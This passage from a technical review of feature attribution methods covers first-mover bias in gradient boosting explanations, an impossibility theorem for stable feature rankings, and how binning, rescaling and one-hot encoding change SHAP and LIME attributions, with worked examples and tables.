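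A larger sample makes the order of the features more stable if their true coefficients differ. If the coefficients are equal, more data shrink the gap between the estimates, but chance still determines which estimate is larger.

### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees. Each new tree fits the residuals, the errors left by the earlier trees, and the model adds a scaled-down version of it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this sequence amplifies small chance differences. Suppose several correlated features are equally useful. Tiny differences in the sampled data determine which one the first tree uses for its top split. If it uses feature A, the tree removes part of A's signal from the residuals, and the other features also become less useful because they carry much of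 the same signal. On this account, A keeps a slight advantage, so later trees split on it a little more often. Over hundreds of trees, the splits and the SHAP credit concentrate on A, though with another random seed they might concentrate on a different feature in the group.

The algebra supports only part of this account. Caraker and colleagues work through two steps of linear boosting in which the outcome is A plus noise. After a first step on A, the gain from using A again is $1/r^2$ times the gain from switching to B, or 1.23 times when the correlation $r$ between A and B is 0.9. But A had the same advantage before the first step, because it is the only feature that affects the outcome.

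If both features affect the outcome equally, linear boosting alternates between them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, a step on A reduces A's covariance with the residuals to 90 percent and B's to 91 percent, so the next step uses B. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to threshold splits, multi-level trees and random column sampling, so the case for first-mover bias depends on experiments.

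The most direct experiment varied the number of trees. The researchers used five features with a correlation of 0.9 and equal true importance, so a fair division would give each feature 20 percent of the group's credit. They measured the leading feature's share in 50 repetitions of the experiment. In a single boosted model, this share grew steadily as they added trees. It stayed flat when they split the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions.

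They also trained one very large model of about 15,000 trees and compared it with the usual procedure of trying 30 settings and keeping the best model. The data had 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group had equal effects on the outcome, and the strength of the effect differed between groups. Stability in the table is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from 50 repetitions, each on newly generated data. Unevenness is the standard deviation of importance within a group, divided by the group's mean importance.

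| Correlation | Stability, usual | Stability, large | Unevenness, usual | Unevenness, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.163 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.203 | 0.213 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.232 | 0.258 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.236 | 0.277 |

The large model was less stable at every level of correlation, including zero, where no correlated features compete for splits. It was also less accurate, with a test error of 0.733 against 0.613 at a correlation of 0.9, so some of its instability may be due to a poor fit. The unevenness figures are better evidence for first-mover bias, because they were almost equal for the two models without correlation and moved further apart as the correlation rose.

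The stability figures look high because the groups differ in strength. If retraining shuffled the features at random within each group but kept the groups in order, the Spearman correlation would still average 0.990. Values of 0.93 to 0.97 mean that features also changed places with members of other groups. This can happen when most of a group's credit is concentrated on one feature, which may then rank above features from a stronger group, while the rest of its group rank below features from a weaker one.

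For the tests on real data, Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the random seeds, which also determined the candidate settings. On a dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, the large model's stability was 0.721, compared with 0.840 for the usual procedure. The two methods' errors differed by less than 2 percent, so poor fit is a less likely explanation here. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, the usual procedure had a stability of only 0.38. It was 0.34 when the procedure chose the best of 200 models instead of 30.

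### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility*, which the same three researchers published in May 2026, addresses rankings in general rather than boosting alone. It considers three properties that someone might want from a feature ranking:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
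- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem has one premise, the Rashomon property. For any two features in a collinear group, the first must have the larger attribution in some model, and the second must have the larger attribution in another. If this holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

To see why, suppose a ranking has all three properties, and take two collinear features, salary and bonus. Because the ranking is complete, it puts one above the other, say salary above bonus. Because it is stable, it keeps this order for every model. But by the premise, some model gives bonus the larger attribution, and a ranking faithful to that model must put bonus first, which is a contradiction. Putting bonus first leads to the same contradiction with a model that gives salary the larger attribution.

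The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The proof does not use Shapley values, so the theorem covers any attribution method for which the premise holds. The theorem adds little to that premise. A single pair of disagreeing models satisfies it, so a ranking counts as unstable even if only one retraining in a million would reverse it. The theorem therefore does not show how often rankings change.

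Reversals are frequent under a further assumption, symmetry, which means that swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and that the training algorithm treats them alike. Every model that ranks one feature higher then has a mirror image that ranks the other higher and has the same expected error, and training is equally likely to produce either. If exact ties never occur, each feature ranks higher in half of all models, so two independently trained models rank them in opposite orders half of the time.

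The paper states that the premise holds at any positive correlation, but the argument for this relies on symmetry. The paper's own examples show that frequent reversals require features to be similar in importance as well as correlated. Across 50 boosted models of the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48 percent. The average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 percent, because their importance differed. Among 32,581 real loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed places, because age contributed about three times as much.

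For the features to change order, retraining must also involve some randomness or a change in the data. Without row and column sampling, 50 XGBoost runs with different seeds gave identical rankings. When the researchers instead trained each of 50 models on a different 80 percent of the rows, 45 of the 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data had flip rates above 10 percent.

Retraining a model can change the main reason for an individual's refusal. The researchers simulated a lender with 10,000 applicants, five income features with correlations of 0.7 and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and looked up the main reason for each refusal. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model. The most common change was between salary and bonus.

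### How uneven the division becomes

*The Attribution Impossibility* also estimates how much more importance a model gives to the leading feature of a correlated group than to another feature in the same group. The answer depends on the type of model:

| Model | Predicted ratio | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | $1/(1-r^2)$ | The leading feature absorbs all of the shared signal, and importance is proportional to the number of splits |
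| Lasso | Infinite | The penalty keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group |
| Random forest with $T$ trees | $1 + O(1/\sqrt{T})$ | The trees choose among the features independently |

For boosting, the paper assumes that the leading feature gets $T/(2-r^2)$ splits and each of the others gets $(1-r^2)T/(2-r^2)$. With 100 trees of one split each and a correlation of 0.9, the leading feature gets 84 splits and its partner gets 16, a ratio of 5.3. The ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

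Measured ratios were much smaller than the formula predicts. The researchers counted splits in XGBoost models with groups of five features. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with one level of splits, 1.3 for three levels, 1.9 for six and 2.5 for ten. At 0.95, the formula gives 10.3, four to eight times the measured values. In the deepest trees, the ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance there has little to do with correlation.

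One reason for the gap is that a single split turns a feature into two values, which can capture at most $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of the variance of a Gaussian feature. The researchers therefore replaced $r^2$ with $\alpha r^2$ and found that $\alpha = 0.60$ fitted the one-level trees well. With this correction, the ratio levels off at 2.5 instead of growing without limit. The assumption that importance is proportional to the number of splits was also inaccurate, since importance per split varied by about 35 percent of its mean in one-level trees and 66 percent in six-level trees. The paper describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

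The researchers did not test the Lasso and random forest ratios experimentally, and the infinite ratio for Lasso does not hold in general. Suppose two features with variance 1 both have a true coefficient of 1, and their correlation is $r = 0.5$. If Lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, then with unlimited data it gives each feature a coefficient of $1 - \lambda/(1+r)$, which is 0.9 when $\lambda = 0.15$. Lasso often drops one of two correlated features, but mainly when they are almost interchangeable or the penalty is heavy.

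In a random forest, one tree's choice of feature does not influence another's. If 100 trees each choose between two equal features at random, a typical split is 55 to 45, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 trees, it is about 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. In practice the ratio may stay further from 1, because all the trees draw their rows from the same training set, which may favour one feature. Even with a ratio of 1.02, the ranking is unstable, because the next forest is as likely to put the other feature first.

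### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often this happens in practice, the researchers surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with different seeds and random samples of 80 percent of the rows and columns. They then ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of 500 rows and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5.

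For each pair of features, they counted how many of the 20 models put the two in the less common order. They classed a dataset as unstable if at least one pair had three or more such models, which is more than 10 percent. A share of 10 percent corresponds to a flip rate of 18 percent over pairs of models.

By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68 percent) were unstable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 56 to 77 percent. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest. When the researchers tested eight datasets with other model settings, between 50 and 75 percent were unstable.

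The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. If the less common order has a true share of 10 percent, the test detects the pair as unstable only 32 percent of the time. The main text also gives the detection rate as 60 percent, but according to the appendix, that figure applies to a true share of 15 percent.

However, low power for a single pair does not mean that the survey undercounts unstable datasets, because one pair is enough to class a whole dataset as unstable. A pair with a true share of 5 percent, which is below the threshold, still crosses it 7.5 percent of the time. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one crossing would be 98 percent. Pairs within a dataset are not independent, but this effect could explain part of the high rate of instability among datasets with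 many features.

The survey also does not support the paper's opening claim that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of datasets, because it gives a pair of features that contribute almost nothing the same weight as the top two. It has no comparison group of uncorrelated pairs, so it cannot show how much of the instability is due to correlation. It does show that reversals somewhere in the ranking are common in boosted models, but not how often they affect the features that people act on.

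### Conditional values can change little and still swap rank

The impossibility theorem also covers conditional SHAP when two features have equal causal effects and, as the mirror-image argument requires, equivalent positions in the causal structure. This is compatible with the result of Miroshnikov and colleagues that conditional values barely change between models with similar predictions, because their result limits the size of the change, while the theorem concerns only which of two values is larger.

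Consider two linear models of features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and a row in which both features equal 2:

| Model | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ | 2.2 and 1.8 | 2.002 and 1.998 |
| $0.9x_1 + 1.1x_2$ | 1.8 and 2.2 | 1.998 and 2.002 |

Both rankings reverse, but each marginal value changes by 0.4 and each conditional value by only 0.004. Readers can see from the conditional values that the features are practically tied, but they can't see this from a ranked list. For the models $f$ and $g$ at the start of this section, the marginal values of 2 and 0 make one feature look clearly more important, even though the choice between the two features is arbitrary.

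The stability inequality also implies that two features can swap places in a global ranking by conditional values only if their importances differ by no more than $\sqrt{2}\,d(f,g)$. The two models in the table are 0.028 apart, so features whose importances differ by more than 0.04 keep their order. No comparable limit exists for marginal values. If two features are exact copies, their conditional values are equal in every model, so the Rashomon property fails and the theorem does not apply.

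*The Attribution Impossibility* concludes that switching to conditional SHAP brings no advantage when two features have equal effects. This is correct for which feature ranks first, but not for the size of the attributions. The paper's experiments cannot settle whether conditional SHAP helps, because they used the SHAP library's interventional mode, which computes marginal values. The paper warns that this mode is not a definitive test of conditional attributions.

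The same experiments leave unclear how much two effects must differ before their ranking is stable, even for marginal SHAP values. For a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, one table in the paper reports a flip rate of 48 percent and another reports zero.

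## What binning a numerical feature does to its attribution

Replacing exact ages with five age groups changes the Shapley values, because grouping discards information. Changing the units of age, such as from years to months, does not affect exact Shapley values if the analyst converts the model and the background data to match.

### Recodings that change nothing

Suppose a credit score rises by 0.5 points per year of age, the average applicant is 40, and one applicant is 30. Age then contributes 0.5 × (30 − 40) = −5 points. If age is measured in months, the applicant's age is 360, the average is 480, and a model that gives the same scores has a coefficient of 0.5/12, so age still contributes (0.5/12) × (360 − 480) = −5 points.

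The same is true of nonlinear recodings. If $u$ is the logarithm of income, the converted model turns $u$ back into income and then applies the old model, $\tilde f(u) = f(e^u)$. Marginal SHAP still forms the same combinations of explained and background rows, but in different units, and the converted model gives the same outputs for them. Every $v(S)$ is therefore unchanged, as are the Shapley values.

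In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021), Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel prove the corresponding result for conditional values when the recoding and its inverse are both smooth. Someone who knows the logarithm of a person's income also knows the income, so the expected prediction is the same given either. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), Owen and Prieur use this argument for a global measure that divides the variance of a model's output among its features, and they require only that each recoding be one-to-one. Sundararajan and Najmi adopt a narrower version as an axiom, under which a temperature should receive the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

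The condition on the background data is easy to overlook. In the first section's gender example, the attribution changed because the reference row kept its zero, which meant a man before the recoding and a woman after it.

The result also does not cover recodings that mix features. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, both features average 0, and a row has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$. The marginal attributions are 2 and 0. If the analyst replaces the two features with their sum and difference, no information is lost, and the model becomes half the sum plus half the difference. Each new feature equals 2 and gets an attribution of 1.

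### Where practice departs from the rule

Analysts usually recode the data and retrain rather than convert a trained model. Amoukou and colleagues note that retraining on recoded data generally produces a different model.

Regularization is one reason an attribution can depend on a feature's unit. Suppose a linear model minimizes the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared coefficient of age, and age is uncorrelated with the other features. With unlimited data, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of age. If age is measured in years with a variance of 100, and $\lambda$ is 100, the penalty halves the coefficient and therefore the attribution. In months the variance is 14,400, and the same penalty shrinks the coefficient by less than 1 percent, so the attribution is almost twice as large as it is in years.

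Putting a feature on a logarithmic scale can change which branch a new case takes in a decision tree, even though the tree chooses how to split the training data using only the order of the values. This is because many implementations put the threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If those values are ages 20 and 40, the threshold is 30 on the original scale but corresponds to 28.3 on the logarithmic scale. A new applicant aged 29 would go left in the first tree and right in the second.

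*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three ways of rescaling features and measured the accuracy of explanations from SHAP and from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one row. The choice of scaling substantially changed the measured accuracy of the explanations but barely changed the models' predictive performance. The study suggests that explanation methods may make implicit assumptions about how features are distributed. Exact Shapley values make no assumption that a matching change of scale could violate, so for SHAP the refitted models, the approximations or the accuracy measure are likelier causes. As the previous section showed, similar predictive performance does not rule out the refitted models.

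Summarizing the background data can break the rule even when the model stays the same. The documentation for SHAP's KernelSHAP explainer suggests such summaries for larger problems. Suppose a score equals the logarithm of income, the background consists of two people with incomes of 10,000 and 90,000, and the applicant earns 40,000. If the analyst replaces the two background rows with their mean income, 50,000, income contributes ln(40/50) = −0.22. If the analyst takes logarithms before averaging, the mean corresponds to an income of 30,000, and income contributes +0.29. If the analyst keeps both background rows, income contributes +0.29 on either scale.

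Some software reduces this problem by rounding. The k-means function in Interpret-Community's `interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans`, adapted from SHAP's, can round each feature value in a summary row to the nearest value of that feature in the data. The summary then contains only values that occur in the data, but the scale still affects which rows are clustered together and which value is nearest.

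### What a frozen model receives after binning

Binning replaces every value in a range with one representative, such as the midpoint of the range or the median of the values in it. Amoukou and colleagues use ten bins per feature, each with about the same number of rows, so that they can find enough matching rows to estimate conditional values. Binning often reduces accuracy only slightly. They reproduce a comparison of random forests on 11 datasets, measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Restricting splits to the edges of ten such bins lowered the AUC by at most 0.02, though using two bins lowered it by as much as 0.14.

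Binning discards information that a model converted to take bins as input cannot recover. If the original model $f$ treats ages 30 and 40 differently and both fall into the same bin, no function of the bin can reproduce its predictions. An analyst can still keep $f$ frozen and replace each age with its bin's representative value. If $q$ denotes this replacement, the predictions become $f(q(x))$ instead of $f(x)$.

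Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, imagine a lender with four applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 40, whom it sorts into two groups, below 50 and 50 or over. To put numbers on this, let the score rise by one point per year of age, let the four applicants be the background data, and let the median age represent each group:

| Applicant | Age | Age after binning | Attribution of age | Attribution after binning |
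|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 40 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Bob | 40 | 40 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Cat | 50 | 50 | +10 | +7.5 |
| Dan | 40 | 40 | 0 | −2.5 |

Binning cuts the attribution of Ann's age by three quarters, because an age of 30 was unusually low and "below 50" is common. It also raises her score by 10 points. Bob's age and score stay the same, but his attribution changes because binning Ann's age raised the background average from 40 to 42.5.

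Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows that these two changes, one to the explained row and one to the background, account for everything that binning does to KernelSHAP when the model is frozen. To compute $v(S)$, KernelSHAP forms spliced rows: $\text{splice}(x,b,S)$ takes the features in $S$ from the explained row $x$ and the others from a background row $b$. Since $q$ acts only on age, it makes no difference whether one splices first and bins the result, or bins both rows first and then splices them:

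$$q(\text{splice}(x,b,S)) = \text{splice}(q(x),q(b),S).$$

Applying the frozen model to both sides and averaging over the background data $B$ gives

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\bigl(q(\text{splice}(x,b,S))\bigr) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\bigl(\text{splice}(q(x),q(b),S)\bigr).$$

The left side is $v(S)$ for the model with binning in front of it. The right side is $v(S)$ for the original model, with a binned row and a binned background. They agree for every set $S$, so the attributions agree as well:

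$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\, x,\, B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\, q(x),\, q(B)).$$

This holds for any background and any sample of feature sets, as long as both sides use the same ones. Patel also checked it numerically on 12 people under two binnings and found a difference of exactly zero.

The identity means that an experiment with a frozen model doesn't isolate an effect of the explainer. The SHAP values are for a different person, compared with a different population, and may be correct for that comparison. Patel regards this as the main limitation of the design, because no experiment that bins the inputs of a frozen model can separate the change in representation from the change in what the model receives.

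The argument relies on splicing, so it applies only to marginal values. Conditional values depend on what can be inferred about the other features from the known ones, and an exact age of 23 is more informative about someone's education or marital status than a wide age group. Explaining $f \circ q$ using a person's exact age can therefore give different attributions from explaining $f$ using their age group.

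Binning does not change a tree model's attributions if no split threshold lies between any age in the explained row or the background and the value that represents its bin. This follows from the identity because a tree uses age only by comparing it with split thresholds, so every output stays the same. With narrower bins, a threshold is less likely to lie between an age and its representative, so the effect should usually shrink as the number of bins grows.

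### Ranks of age in census data

Hwang and colleagues tested binning on ACS Income, a dataset from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Their version covers 46,144 people in Virginia in 2018. They used XGBoost to predict from eight features whether someone earns more than $50,000, and encoded each categorical feature as a set of yes/no columns.

The paper's best-known example keeps the model fixed and divides age into 12 bins of equal width, each represented by its median age. For one person, age fell from first to fifth place, a drop of four positions that the paper reports as five. The caption gives the attribution of age as 0.99 before binning and 0.37 after, but the main text gives the first number as −0.59, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The predicted class was the same under both explanations.

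If the bins run from 17 to 94, the limits the paper uses elsewhere, each is about 6.4 years wide, and binning moved this person's age by no more than about six years. A boosted model's output can jump at a single threshold, so a move of that size can produce the effect, but one person chosen to illustrate it doesn't show how common it is. In a second illustration, from a dataset on public health insurance, the age of a 22-year-old became almost irrelevant once the explanation used an age range, in which 22 no longer stood out.

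In the larger study of ACS Income, the researchers trained a new classifier on the binned data for each way of binning age, then explained its predictions for binned inputs. They used bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of people. With five or ten bins, age's rank shifted by as much as 20 positions for some people. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places.

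As the number of bins grew, age moved closer to its original importance. Its average attribution rose, its average rank moved towards the top, and it became the leading feature for a larger share of people. A coarse age group gives a model less information about income than an exact age does, so a model trained on coarse groups should rely more on other features. Part of the fall in age's rank therefore accurately reflects the model's reduced use of age.

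Attribution ranks changed most for people in the third equal-width bin, and the changes differed between people the model classified correctly and those it misclassified. An average over everyone can therefore hide a large change in the explanations for one age group.

These experiments do not show how much of the change comes from binning alone, because each new model may divide credit differently among correlated features even without binning. Retraining models on the original ages, as a control, would give an estimate of that part. For the frozen example, the corresponding control is to repeat the explanation with the same inputs, which would measure the explainer's sampling noise. Patel notes that the 2025 study did not compare its effects with that noise.

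The results still matter for audits, because a routine choice of bins could hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as age.

### Binning compared with the noise floor

Patel ran the missing comparison on a frozen model, using UCI Adult, an older census dataset where the task is also to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on 32,561 people, froze it, and explained its predictions for 120 people from the test set. Patel grouped age into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal-width bins, every age below 41.3 became 29.2.

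Patel took several precautions to make the comparison cleaner. The model turned its categorical features into 106 columns internally, but the explainers were given only the 12 original features, so each feature had one attribution and one rank. The background data were 40 real rows rather than averaged ones, because averaging two occupation codes does not produce a meaningful occupation. Patel switched off KernelSHAP's feature selection, which by default keeps only ten features in current versions of the library and could have set the attributions of the other two to zero.

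Patel measured the noise floor by running KernelSHAP on the unbinned inputs with different random seeds. Each run sampled 1,500 of the 4,096 possible feature sets, and for a typical person the attribution of age changed by 0.00036 between runs, or 0.036 percentage points of probability. In the table, the change is the median over the 120 people, the ratio is that change divided by the noise floor, and a class flip is a change in the predicted income class. The rank correlation is the median Spearman correlation between a person's feature importance rankings before and after binning.

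| Binning | Change in age's attribution | Ratio to noise floor | Class flips | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bins, equal width | 0.0215 | 59.4 | 5.8% | 0.979 |
| 5 bins, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 1.7% | 0.993 |
| 10 bins, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.8% | 1.000 |
| 3 bins, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17.0 | 1.7% | 0.993 |
| 5 bins, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 3.3% | 0.993 |
| 10 bins, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 1.000 |

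All six changes exceed the noise floor, and the differences are all statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratios are high partly because the floor is low. With ten equal-frequency bins, the typical change is 0.09 percentage points, which few readers of an explanation would notice. With three equal-width bins, it is 2.2 points, or about 5 percent of the sum of all features' absolute attributions.

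Both three-bin versions moved ages by an average of 6.4 years, but the equal-width version changed the attribution more than three times as much as the other. The effect therefore depends on which ages move and how steeply the model responds to them, as well as on how far they move.

The model's predictions hardly changed. Between one and seven of the 120 people switched class, depending on the binning. The AUC on the full test set was 0.9138 with the original ages and never fell below 0.9097. But between 45 and 94 percent of people kept their predicted class while the attribution of their age changed by an amount larger than 95 percent of the differences between repeated runs. Checking accuracy after the change in preprocessing would not have revealed these changes in attribution.

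With three equal-width bins, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.5 percentage points, about a quarter of the median change in age's attribution. Age's attribution can change more than the prediction because binning the background data shifts the baseline even if the person's own prediction stays the same, as in Bob's case. Changes in the attributions of other features can also offset the change for age. Still, people whose predictions changed more tended to have larger changes in age's attribution, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76.

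The rankings were nearly stable. With 12 features, a Spearman correlation of 0.993 corresponds to one swap between neighbours, and 0.979 to three such swaps or to one feature moving two places. The median overlap of the top three features was 100 percent under every binning. Age moved by at least one place for 80 percent of people with three equal-width bins, but its median shift was zero in the other five versions. Someone who reads only the top three features would usually see no difference, though one might be visible in the sizes of the attributions.

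### The comparison with LIME

If LIME reacted to binning as strongly as SHAP, the problem would be with local explanations in general. LIME draws random variations of the row being explained, gives more weight to those close to it, and fits a linear model to the original model's predictions for them. Its usual software bins continuous features by default, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes. Patel switched this off because otherwise the explanations meant to use unbinned ages would have used binned ones too.

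As a share of each explanation's total absolute attribution, the change in age's attribution was 3 to 14 times larger for SHAP than for LIME, while LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. LIME's change exceeded its own noise floor only with three bins. It was 3.2 times the floor with equal-width bins and 1.15 times the floor with bins holding equal numbers of people. The second result is fragile, because the change fell just below the floor when Patel measured it as a share of the total.

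A change below the noise floor means that a user who runs LIME once before binning and once after, with different seeds, could not tell the effect of binning from chance. Binning may still have had an effect, because Patel used the same random draws for the binned and unbinned explanations but different draws for the noise floor.

Patel offers three explanations for the difference between the methods and does not choose among them:

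- SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so any change in that difference has to appear in some feature's attribution. LIME's linear model can absorb it in the intercept.
- LIME varies the original ages and fits a straight line to predictions that now change in steps. If its neighbourhood spans several bins, the line averages over the steps. The identity for KernelSHAP does not hold for LIME, and Patel found differences of up to 0.016 between coefficients from the two versions.
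- LIME's noise may hide an effect as large as SHAP's.

The third explanation fits the design least well. The binned and unbinned explanations share their random draws, so much of the noise should cancel, yet LIME's median change was still only 0.0001 with ten equal-width bins. Patel proposes narrowing LIME's neighbourhood until it is smaller than a bin, which should make the effect appear if averaging over steps is the cause.

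LIME's usual quality measure, the fit of its linear models, did not reveal the effect of binning. The median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under all binnings, including the one that clearly changed LIME's attribution to age.

### Why one study finds large shifts in rank and the other almost none

The shift of 20 positions comes from retrained models, while Patel's main results come from a frozen one. Patel also trained a second forest on ages grouped into five equal-frequency bins and explained its predictions for 60 people. Age's share of the total attribution changed by 0.0199, about twice the 0.0101 for the frozen model with the same binning. Retraining seems to add to the effect, although this comparison uses fewer people and changes the model and the data together.

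The two studies also rank different things. ACS Income has eight features, so age could move by at most seven places if each feature had one rank. Age can move 20 places in the ranking by Hwang and colleagues only because that ranking includes separate yes/no columns. Many such columns can have small, similar attributions, so a modest fall in age's attribution can put it below many of them. Patel ranks 12 whole features, so the largest possible shift there is 11.

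The figures that attracted attention also describe different parts of the distribution. Twenty positions is the largest shift that Hwang and colleagues report, while Patel's correlations are medians over 120 people. A median of 0.993 is compatible with large changes in a few people's rankings. Readers can therefore infer little about the risk to a particular applicant from the median, or about the typical applicant from the maximum.

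The models and datasets also differ. Hwang and colleagues explained boosted trees and took the sign of the summed attributions as the predicted class, which suggests that their attributions were in log-odds. Patel's were in probabilities. Patel's forest averages 200 trees with at least ten training rows in every leaf, which tends to smooth its response to age. How far age falls in the ranking also depends on the attributions of the features just below it, which vary between datasets. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Apart from the small retraining test, Patel's results cover one feature, one dataset and one frozen forest, so the low rate of rank changes may not carry over to boosted models.

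## What happens when one feature becomes several columns, or several become one

Binning changes the values of a feature such as age but leaves it as one column. Other encodings change the number of columns. One-hot encoding, for example, replaces occupation with a yes/no column for each job category. SHAP normally treats every column as a player, so such an encoding also changes the number of players. As with the duplicated debt column earlier, this can change the attributions even when the predictions stay the same.

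### Splitting a player

Suppose a game pays 1 if players A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. Whichever arrives second adds the whole amount, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now divide A into two players, A1 and A2. The result depends on whether the game needs both parts of A or only one:

| Players | The game pays 1 if | Total for A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A and B are present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
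| A1, A2, B | all three are present | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A1, A2, B | B and at least one part of A are present | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When all three players are required, the last to arrive adds the 1. Each player is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. When one part of A is enough, B adds the 1 unless it arrives first, so B gets 2/3 and each part of A gets 1/6. With $k$ parts instead of two, A's total is $k/(k+1)$ if all of them are required and $1/(k+1)$ if any one is enough. With ten parts, A would get about 91 percent of the credit in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

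If A and B do not interact, splitting A into several columns does not change A's total attribution or B's. For example, if A always adds 3 and B always adds 2, the attributions of A's columns sum to 3 and B's attribution is still 2.

Game theorists study this as a form of manipulation, in which players merge or split to get a larger share. *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012) collects results on which allocation rules can resist it. In machine learning, the person who prepares the data usually splits the features, often without considering how this will affect the explanations.

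### Redundant columns and impossible rows

One-hot encoding a yes/no feature gives two columns with the same information. Suppose 20 percent of people smoke, and a linear model adds 10 points of risk for smoking. The model can express this through either column or through both. For a non-smoker, the marginal values are:

| Model | smoker=yes | smoker=no |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × yes | −2 | 0 |
| 10 − 10 × no | 0 | −2 |
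| 5 + 5 × yes − 5 × no | −1 | −1 |

The three models make the same predictions and give smoking a total attribution of −2. But if exercise has an attribution of −1.5, it ranks first among the columns in the third model and second in the other two. A penalty on the squared coefficients favours the third model, because the squares of two coefficients of 5 add up to 50, while the square of one coefficient of 10 is 100. Hwang and colleagues warn that an explanation with both smoking columns can list the same fact twice. It can also confuse readers, for example by giving high importance to smoker=yes being 0 and low importance to smoker=no being 1.

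Analysts often drop one column to avoid this redundancy. *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, a tutorial for Seldon's explanation library Alibi, drops one for each of the eight categorical features in a version of the Adult census data. The 12 original features still become 49 columns, so the number of possible feature sets rises from 4,096 to about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$.

One-hot columns also make marginal SHAP evaluate the model on rows that cannot occur. Suppose the explained person works in sales and a background person works in farming. If SHAP takes the sales column from the first and the farming column from the second, the combined row has two occupations, and if it does the reverse, the row has none. Whenever two people have different occupations, half of all feature sets produce one of these errors. If they differ in eight one-hot encoded features, only one set in 256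 avoids such errors entirely.

Dropping a column changes the errors but doesn't remove them. If the analyst drops the "teacher" column, a row of zeros means "teacher", so the splice that previously had no occupation now describes a teacher, although neither of the two people teaches. The attributions can therefore depend on which column the analyst drops.

A model that has learned an interaction can treat these impossible rows in different ways. Suppose a model outputs 1 for smokers who work with asbestos and 0 for everyone else. The explained person is a smoker who works with asbestos, and the background is one person with neither risk. If smoking is a single player, each risk gets 1/2. With two smoking columns, the result depends on how the model combines them:

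| The model outputs 1 for asbestos workers if | Total for smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| yes = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| yes = 1 and no = 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| yes = 1 or no = 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

These are the three games from the start of this section. The models differ only on rows that cannot occur, where both smoking columns are 1 or both are 0, but smoking gets twice as much credit in the second model as in the third.

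### Adding up the columns of a category

Many analysts add up the SHAP values of a categorical feature's columns to get one number for the feature. Hwang and colleagues do this for race, and the R function *collapse_shap* automates it. The asbestos example shows why this sum can differ from the value the feature gets when it is treated as one player. Asbestos can come only before or after smoking if smoking is one player, but if smoking is two columns, asbestos can also come between them, when one column is known and the other is not.

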